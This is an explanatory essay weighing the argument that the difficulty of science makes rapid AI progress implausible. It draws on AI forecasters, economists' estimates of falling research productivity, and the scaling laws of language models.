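# Is rapid AI progress plausible when science has usually been hard?

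## What is the argument from the difficulty of science?

The argument from the difficulty of science is a reason to doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will keep improving fast. Most scientific progress has taken many people many years, with a lot of failure, and making AI more capable looks like a scientific problem too. AI companies nonetheless predict that their systems will soon overtake human experts, largely because the companies will train them with more computing power. A sceptic can reply that scientists hardly ever make such fast progress mainly by adding more resources.

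The systems in dispute are mostly language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce text. A language model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word across a huge collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good score. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this second stage to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.

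A prior is how probable someone judges a claim to be before considering the specific evidence about it. People often base a prior on past cases that seem similar enough, which are called the reference class. For example, someone wondering whether a kitchen renovation will finish on time can start by asking how many kitchen renovations do. They could also ask how many of the builder's past jobs finished on time. These two reference classes can give quite different answers, and there is no general rule for choosing between them.

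### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Progress in science is usually hard-won.
2. Making AI more capable is a scientific problem of that kind.
3. Hard problems rarely yield to the repetition of one simple recipe.
4. Rapid gains from scaling are therefore improbable, and the recent evidence is too weak to overturn that judgement.

Scaling means retraining a general neural network with more compute and data, with little change to the method. Rapid gains are improvements that take AI from below expert level to above it on many kinds of task within a few years.

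Almost everyone agrees that science is hard, but "hard" can mean that advances take a lot of effort or that they come slowly. Only slowness supports the conclusion that rapid AI progress is implausible. If a field needs ten times the effort for its next advance and gets it, the field moves as fast as before. So the argument requires difficulty to grow faster than people can add money, researchers and machines.

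The second premise groups AI with subjects like physics or cancer biology. It would fail if improving AI were closer to engineering, where people can often scale up something that works without fully understanding why it works. Some AI researchers have described their field in roughly those terms. Terry Winograd in 1977 and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft four decades later both compared it to alchemy, in which people mix ingredients to see what happens. The comparison supports both sides, because researchers without a theory can't promise that their next attempt will be better, but they also don't need a theory to keep trying.

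Even if simple recipes are rare across science as a whole, AI could have one. If one field in a hundred has such a recipe, AI may be that field, and AI's own record is better evidence of whether it is than the record of the other ninety-nine. Supporting the premise requires either showing that past AI gains came mainly from something other than scaling or giving a reason to think that scaling is about to stop working.

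The fourth premise depends on how low the prior is and how likely the evidence would be without rapid gains, but people who make the argument seldom state either. Good evidence easily overturns a prior of one in twenty but barely changes a prior of one in a million. Evidence is weak only if it would have turned up anyway, without rapid gains. There is considerable evidence to explain away. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and came close to the best high-school competitors in 2025. By the summer of 2026, they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

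### Who makes the argument, and how

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made an early form of this argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell writes that since the 1950s, AI has repeatedly gone from confident predictions and heavy funding to disappointment and cuts. Mitchell traces the overconfidence to four mistakes. People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus likened to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. They assume that what is easy for humans is easy for machines, though seeing and walking have turned out harder to automate than chess. They use words such as "understand" and "read" for programs that do something much more limited. They also assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain and can be separated from the body and emotion.

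Mitchell's most useful point for the dispute about recent evidence is that benchmarks measure less than their names suggest. A "reading comprehension" test covers only a small part of that skill, and a model can often score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. This was a strong reason to discount the scores of 2021, but it is a much weaker reason to discount a solution to an open problem, because there was no known answer for the model to have picked up. Some of the essay has dated in other ways. Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the long-promised technologies that had proved unexpectedly hard. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a later essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell acknowledges the recent achievements in mathematics, biology and weather prediction but still doubts that language models understand language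 as people do.

The warning about first steps has held up better. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could also do anything a human can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be one more benchmark. AI has since won gold, and Patel concedes in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right.

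Other sceptics make the second premise concrete by naming the science that remains to be done. On this view artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think and learn as competently as a person, has to wait for six problems in basic research:

- Hierarchical planning is the handling of tasks that contain smaller tasks. Moving house includes hiring a van, which includes comparing prices.
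- Continual learning means learning that never stops. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed once developers release it.
- Learning from video is harder than learning from text because a word carries meaning and a single pixel does not. A model can assign a probability to each possible next word, but the possible next frames of a film are too many to list.
- Data efficiency is learning from few examples. AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II, began with 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes each, that is more than 18 years of uninterrupted play.
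- Generalization is competence in situations that the training data barely cover. It differs from having many skills, since a program that has mastered 57 games may be helpless at the next one.
- Reliability matters because a system that is right 90% of the time can be nearly useless where people are right 99.999% of the time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, this would be the likeliest reason, though Sutskever did not expect them to.

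These sceptics hold that language models have made no progress on any of the six, and that nobody can predict when a discovery in basic science will happen. They conclude that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that nobody can say when it might arrive after that.

"No progress" is now too strong. A model that works for days on an open mathematical problem has to break it into parts and go beyond its training data. Two other items on the list seem better supported. Current models need trillions of words to learn a language, while people do not. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also said in May 2026 that the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs was still missing, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported. AI results in mathematics over the following months are evidence against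 the part about breakthroughs. The list also rests on the assumption that AI must solve each problem to match people, but a system that learns inefficiently can still outperform a person wherever there is plenty of data.

The broadest recent version is a column by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management. Bloomberg first published it in autumn 2026, and The Korea Times republished it as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. One of Mukunda's examples is theoretical physics, where progress was quick in the years after the quantum revolution, but foundational breakthroughs then became harder to find even though instruments kept improving. Chip-making shows the same pattern, with a doubling of density now taking more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Mukunda's explanation is that intelligence achieves most where feedback is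 quick and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. In cancer research, an experiment on living systems can take years to produce a result. People apply intelligence first to the problems where it helps most, so the remaining problems are the ones where it helps least.

Mukunda's other examples are about inputs that thinking cannot replace. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while 80% went to plants to make uranium and plutonium. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

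These examples concern what intelligence can accomplish, not whether AI systems will become more intelligent. Even with a more capable model, researchers would still have to wait for the clinical trial, but that wait does not show that nobody will build the model. Physicists in 1975 were presumably about as clever as physicists in 1926, so the physics example shows what happens when problems get harder and ability stays the same. AI companies are forecasting that ability will rise. Mukunda concedes that the steep curve "is real in mathematics" but doubts that it extends far beyond that field.

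### The case for the simple recipe

Opponents of this argument also appeal to history, but to the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. Chess researchers spent years encoding what masters know, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton says, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

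If that is right, the third premise uses the wrong reference class, because simple recipes tend to win in AI. But Sutton's cases show only that computation wins eventually, which took decades in Go. They also cover several different methods, so they do not show that one method keeps working as it is scaled up. Sutton himself is sceptical about language models. Patel's paraphrase of the objection is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

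In 2017, two years before Sutton, Dario Amodei made a stronger claim in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, circulated it while he was a researcher at OpenAI, and the journalist Kevin Roose published its first ten pages in 2026 in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei wrote that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" that training then shapes. He compared this to making snowflakes, which can't be assembled from bits of ice with tweezers but form on their own when the temperature, pressure and humidity are right. Several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the memo changed how they thought about AI, and Roose credits it with leading the company to scale up its language models.

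Amodei restated the hypothesis in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei argues that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep absorbing more compute, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. The main example is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did not carry its skill over to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, without having trained on that task. Amodei sees the same thing happening with reinforcement learning, where scores rise steadily as training lengthens. Amodei calls the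 gap in data efficiency a "genuine puzzle" but guesses that it does not matter.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that another year or two of the same trend would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei runs a company that sells these models, which is a reason for caution, although the 2017 memo predates the company. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that scaling laws are not laws of nature but "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and thinks the trend has already begun to fade. The comparison is fair, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was still a good guide for decades.

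Advocates of scaling also accept that each advance is harder than the last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes this line to attack the idea that intelligence comes in amounts at all. Taken at face value, Altman's formula implies steep diminishing returns. A logarithm rises by one equal step each time resources multiply by the same factor, so if the first step takes 10 units of resources in total and the factor is 10, the second brings the total to 100 and the third to 1,000. Advocates are betting that resources will keep multiplying and that the steps will remain worth having.

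### Three claims the argument could be aimed at

"Rapid AI progress" can mean at least three things, and the argument does not bear equally on all of them.

The most modest claim is that capabilities will keep rising quickly for some years. This requires only that more compute, along with any new methods, keeps producing better models. The difficulty of science is weak evidence against this claim, because AI research was already hard when the recent gains were made. The trend already reflects that difficulty, so a sceptic has to explain why the difficulty should now increase faster than before. The claim would still be true if the gains remained concentrated in verifiable tasks, where someone can check the results easily and reliably.

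A bolder claim is that AI will match experts at research in general. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that Patel now predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The sceptic's case is much stronger against this claim, because in many sciences nobody can tell soon after an idea is proposed how good it is. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model, which put the Sun at the centre and gave the planets circular orbits, was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. A training process that rewarded accurate prediction would have rejected the better theory. Like Mukunda, Amodei places the uncertainty in tasks that are hard to verify, such as a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Amodei told Patel that this was the one fundamental doubt, and that there was a 90% chance of the "country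 of geniuses" within ten years. Amodei expects skill at checkable tasks to carry over to the rest and says that it has already started to. The claim depends mainly on how far that skill carries over, which a list of solved mathematics problems can't establish.

The last claim is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. People often confuse this with the automation of AI research. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* reproduces a January 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Even if that happened, progress could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last and the AI researchers did not get better fast enough to compensate. So the difficulty of science applies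 directly to the claim of self-sustaining acceleration. The record of scaling gives that claim little support because it comes from years in which companies kept multiplying their compute. AI research does have quicker feedback than cancer research, so AI might master it well before it masters biology. But automating only part of the work limits the speedup. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous doubles the project's speed, and any further speedup has to come from the other half.

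## How hard has scientific progress been, and has hard meant slow?

Economists have tried to measure how hard-won progress is, which makes it possible to check the argument's first premise against numbers. The best-known attempt is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They begin with an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

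The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in a measure of progress, such as the number of transistors (tiny switches) that fit on a computer chip. Research productivity is the growth that each researcher contributes. The economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant. If it did, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, and a fixed number of researchers would keep a field growing at the same rate indefinitely.

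A headcount of researchers leaves out the equipment that laboratories buy and ignores differences in ability. Bloom and colleagues instead divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of male university graduates. A company that spends $10 million on R&D when the average graduate earns $50,000 has 200 effective researchers, however it splits the money between staff and equipment. A researcher on half the average salary counts as half a researcher, which adjusts for ability if pay reflects it.

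### Chips, crops and medicines

The density of transistors on chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, which is growth of 35% a year. Using the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the industry's effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Gautam Mukunda's column uses this figure. Density grew no faster, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much growth at the end of the period as at the start. That is a fall of nearly 7% a year, or half every ten years. Even so, doubling every two years for 43 years multiplied density by about three million.

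The other case studies also show effort rising and research productivity falling, though the pace of improvement differs a lot between them.

| What improved | Pace of improvement | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% a year | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| US corn yields, 1969–2009 | about 1.5% a year (average of four crops) | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
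| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | little trend in the yearly number | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, 1968–2011 | no large trend | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| US output per unit of labour and capital, since the 1930s | about 1.5% a year | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Some of these numbers depend on what counts as relevant research. The corn figures cover only research on seeds. Adding research on pests and weeds cuts the rise in effort to 5-fold and the fall in productivity to 12-fold. For cotton, the broader count shows productivity rising by 1.3% a year. The heart disease figures measure effort by the number of published clinical trials. Counting all publications instead gives a fall in productivity of only 5-fold.

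Progress can also get easier for a while. In cancer research, the number of years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at American companies listed on the stock market to find out whether these cases are typical. Their measures of innovation here are crude, since a company's sales can grow for many reasons. Among 469 companies with data for three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell 9-fold on average, though it rose at about 12% of them. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews later work that found similar declines among companies in Germany and China. In Japanese manufacturing, research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant.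 The review also covers a 2020 thesis on machine learning, which found that research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold without any visible speed-up in progress.

The first premise is therefore mostly right if it means that progress keeps needing more effort.

### Price and speed

The difficulty of scientific progress can be measured by the research effort needed for a fixed percentage improvement, such as one doubling. Progress is slow when each improvement takes a long time. For chips, the effort needed per doubling rose 18-fold, but each doubling still took two years because companies increased their research effort to match.

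The American economy shows a similar pattern, even though it grows far more slowly. Economists often measure its technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of research effort, fell 41-fold after the 1930s. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth for less than a factor of two. So the extra difficulty mostly led to more research effort rather than slower growth.

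How quickly the price rises matters a great deal. Bloom and colleagues describe it with a second formula:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the effective number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how strongly past progress makes further progress harder. Each time the technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^β times as many researchers. To estimate β, the economists divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, β is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so each doubling raises the number of researchers needed by about 15%. For the economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so each doubling raises the number needed more than tenfold.

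Per doubling, progress has been far easier in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though research productivity fell faster in chips. Chips went through more than twenty doublings in that time, while TFP growth of 1.5% a year takes almost half a century to produce one.

Transistors and economic output have different units, so comparing them may seem unfair. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by also calculating β from the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity. In a version that assumes graduate wages grew one percentage point a year faster, β is 0.3 for semiconductors and 2.5 for the whole economy, which is still a large gap.

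The formula also implies that if the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, growth in density would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and a doubling would have taken eight years instead of two. Density would still have risen about a thousandfold. This is only arithmetic on a fitted formula, but it shows that rising difficulty is compatible with a lot of progress even when nobody adds researchers, provided that β is small.

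When effort grows steadily, the formula implies that the rate of improvement settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β. Effort grew by roughly 7% a year in chips and about 4% in the whole economy. That gap is much too small to explain why chips improved at 35% a year and the economy at 1.5%, so most of the difference comes from β. Money still mattered, and chips attracted a lot of it because almost every industry could use better ones.

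The sceptic's argument therefore depends on β being high for AI.

### Why each step costs more

The simplest explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. Economists sometimes call this fishing out, because fish take longer to catch when fewer are left in the pond. But each discovery also gives later researchers more to work with. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, points out that the particle accelerators at CERN are far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but that physicists now have computers and better materials to build them with. Nintil says it has no good explanation for why projects should get harder faster than tools improve.

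Another explanation is that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation needs more education to reach the frontier. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that researchers respond by studying for longer and specializing more narrowly. Both responses reduce what each person can do alone, so researchers rely more on teams. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones derived six predictions from this idea and found evidence consistent with all six in data on individual inventors.

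Jones also studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), their average age at the time of their achievement rose by six years over the 20th century. Innovators became much less productive when young and did not make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age.

A third possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research went into it first, this expansion must have brought in weaker candidates. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to university.

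Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings because nobody can observe it directly. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than the average researcher. People who move into research earn more than the graduates who stay outside it, so the graduates closest to becoming researchers seem more able than the average graduate outside research. Earnings also became more unequal among researchers, as we would expect if a wider range of people had joined.

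Ekerdt and Wu provide more direct evidence in a supplement updated in July 2026. They compared two groups of Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Test scores among those who became scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later group, while scores among other workers did not change in this way. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s also received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the difference in citations could partly reflect experience rather than ability, especially if new inventors now have more to learn.

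Halving researchers' ability would by itself halve research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the economy fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so most of the decline would remain unexplained. The part due to ability should also stop growing once the research workforce stops expanding as a share of all workers. Allowing for this, Ekerdt and Wu predict a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high as the usual models imply. In one standard model, that means annual growth about half a percentage point higher.

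These explanations would apply to AI systems to different degrees. Long training and a shortage of talented people limit human researchers, but if the easy ideas have run out, that is a problem for anyone who works on the subject, including an AI system.

### Objections to the measurements

The most basic objection is that nobody knows what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth, and they admit that this is only a convenient definition. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows how much measured research productivity depends on that definition. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors added per year grew more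 than a million-fold over that period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar complaint. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was. The next doubling therefore adds far more transistors than the first did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people.

What's New Under the Sun uses cooks who invent one recipe a year to show how percentage growth can fall without research getting harder. Their collection grows by 10% in a year when it holds ten recipes and by 1% when it holds a hundred, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before. The reply is that a constant research budget buys better computers and instruments as the economy grows. Under reasonable assumptions, this should keep the percentage growth rate constant, but the evidence shows that it doesn't. The review also notes that people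 mostly care about the percentage rate because they are used to it.

In a September 2021 reply, printed with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and colleagues repeat that ideas have no natural unit and say their real claim is that exponential growth is becoming harder to achieve. They argue that if some technologies improve only by a fixed amount each year while research effort grows exponentially, that strengthens the claim. This seems right, but it makes the claim narrower than their paper's title suggests. Their measurements show how much effort it takes to keep up the usual pace of growth, not whether a good idea takes more work to think of.

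Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of an idea changes between case studies. For chips and crops it is a percentage improvement, but for diseases it is a number of years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line. If economists choose the unit to fit the past trend, the output of ideas will always look steady, and research productivity will simply be the inverse of the number of researchers. This is a good reason not to compare the size of the declines across fields. It weakens the chip example less, because growth there was exponential.

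The growth in the number of people working on chip density is less certain, because it depends heavily on which companies and which spending one includes. An early draft that Bloom and colleagues circulated in January 2017 put it at more than 75-fold, while the main estimate in the later version is 18-fold. Other ways of counting the industry give 8-fold to 26-fold, and counting Intel alone gives 347-fold.

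Guzey and colleagues try to push the number down as far as they can:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors cuts the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found.
- If half of the remaining work now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the best engineers have left for software, and the average chip researcher has only a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears.
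- If older companies are also half as good at turning ideas into products, chip ideas have become twice as easy to find.

This exercise is hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed per doubling stayed constant. They use it to show that the 18-fold figure is fragile. They also give a good example of why wages, which Bloom and colleagues use to adjust for ability, can be a poor measure of talent. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, while the average male graduate earned about $20,500. It is hard to believe that Wozniak was only 22% more productive than the average graduate.

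Nintil's recount is probably the best test of whether the conclusion holds. Intel dominates the industry's R&D spending, and it may have become less efficient. Its rival AMD improved its processors about 6-fold on one speed test between 2016 and 2020, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel, while AMD's research spending stayed flat. So Nintil looked only at the firms that pack transistors closer together, which are TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips other companies design, and its equipment suppliers. Their effective research effort still rose 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil concludes that no plausible choice of companies makes research productivity constant.

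Research also has aims that the case studies don't measure, such as chips that use less power or crops that survive drought. *What's New Under the Sun* acknowledges this but argues that it probably can't explain so large a change. For research productivity in chips to have stayed constant, the share of research devoted to transistor density would need to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

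The 41-fold decline for the whole economy is much less reliable than the decline for chips, because TFP is a poor measure of innovation. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled and Italian technology is very unlikely to have got worse.

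That matters because the case studies can't show whether progress is getting harder overall, so the argument relies on economy-wide figures. Progress in any one field may slow while new fields keep opening up, as electric power followed steam and semiconductors came later. Bloom and colleagues consider this possibility and use TFP to argue against it, but if TFP doesn't track innovation, the question remains open. The case for rising difficulty is strong within established technologies but uncertain for science and technology as a whole.

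### How often has improvement been fast for decades?

The sceptic's third premise was that repeating one simple recipe rarely solves hard problems. Moore's law is a partial counterexample. For half a century, the industry improved chips largely by making transistors smaller and packing more of them into the same space. But each round of shrinking needed new research, and companies treated the next doubling as a target for their research programmes.

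Corn yields rose in much the same way that chips improved, by packing things closer together. What's New Under the Sun reports that a corn plant in Iowa produced about as much grain in 2020 as in 1963, but yields more than doubled because farmers fitted more than twice as many plants on each acre. That took more than half a century, while chips made a similar gain in two or three years. A simple method can therefore keep working for a long time and still be slow. Its speed depends on how much each repetition adds and how quickly repeating it gets harder.

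Of the eight areas Bloom and colleagues cover in detail (chips, four crops, new drugs, cancer and heart disease), only chips improved fast enough to double every few years. Yields of the four crops took roughly half a century to double. The medical measures show no lasting acceleration, and American life expectancy has risen by 1.8 years per decade since 1950, compared with 3.8 in the first half of the twentieth century.

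One in eight is a shaky estimate of how often a technology improves that quickly. Moore's law was already famous for its speed when economists chose to study it, which probably biases the estimate upward. The estimate may also be biased downward, because half the list is crops, which face similar biological limits and shouldn't count as four independent cases. For a technology with a clear measure of performance, a prior between one in fifty and one in ten seems fair. Fast, sustained improvement is then unusual, but fairly modest evidence could still make it likely.

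This prior applies to a technology about which nothing else is known. It does not apply directly to one that has already improved quickly for ten years, though we can't tell from the record how long such a run will last. Chip density kept doubling for more than four decades. Cancer research became more productive for about ten years, then much less productive. Nintil notes that some technologies improve faster than exponentially for a time, while others improve linearly.

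A sceptic should assign a lower prior to AI matching experts across all the sciences than to its measured capabilities continuing to rise quickly. Whole sciences have no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can say how often one has doubled. They also consist of many kinds of work, and rapid improvement in one kind does not necessarily speed up the rest. The American economy included the chip industry throughout this period, yet overall productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. AI could likewise improve very quickly on tasks with a clear score and much more slowly at research in general.

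## Why does adding compute and data improve AI, and at what cost?

Chips kept improving for decades because each doubling of density raised the research effort needed for the next one by only about 15%. To judge whether scaling can sustain progress in AI the same way, we need to know how much a model improves when developers add compute, and how long they can keep adding it. Since 2020, researchers have measured the improvement by fitting scaling laws.

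### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.3 if the probability was one tenth.

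Predicting the next word of a text draws on many skills. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to multiply, and predicting the next line of a computer program takes some idea of what the program is for. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to supply them. Developers can therefore use the same training method on legal contracts and chemistry papers, which is the main reason one method could improve a model at many tasks at once.

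### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers. The loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by 5%, whether the model was small or large. For training compute the relationship was:

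loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute therefore cut the loss by a little over 3%, and this held across a 100-million-fold range of compute. The design of the network mattered much less. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. This is direct evidence against the sceptic's third premise, because developers could improve a model by enlarging it without redesigning it. Dario Amodei, whose 2017 memo had made much the same claim, co-wrote the paper.

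Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to end, because human writing is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. They also noticed that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, so the formulas had to fail by then. Companies have since gone well beyond that point, so the 2020 formulas can't describe today's models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

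Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a minimum built in:

loss = floor + loss from limited size + loss from limited data

One term in the loss formula is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are power laws that shrink as the model gets more parameters and trains on more tokens, respectively.

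The results from Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice to developers. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They traced the difference partly to the earlier training set-up, which had made shorter training runs look less effective than they were. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

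When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the new formula, they found a mistake in it too. The software that fitted it had stopped too early, and the published error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph and fitted the formula again, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

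loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

We can use this version to compare two DeepMind models. Gopher followed the usual practice of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
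| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it learned from. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Like Gopher, GPT-3 and several other large models of the period had trained on only about 300 billion tokens. So scaling worked even when developers followed poor advice, but they paid more than they needed to.

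### What each improvement costs

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years.

Some critics conclude that scaling works very badly, and that the graphs look encouraging only because each step along the horizontal axis stands for ten times more compute than the last. If accuracy is the inverse of the loss, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists usually give up on methods whose compute needs grow much more slowly. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before. Most industries would struggle to sustain a product that needed 70 times the resources for each clear improvement.

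These critics are right that the returns diminish steeply, but the millionfold figure comes from the formula without a floor. If the floor is 1.82, a model with a loss of 2 can never reach 1. Developers can still halve the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. If they balance model size and data, the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues implies that this takes about 49 times as much compute, while the original coefficients imply about 88 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, either increase would take between two and three years.

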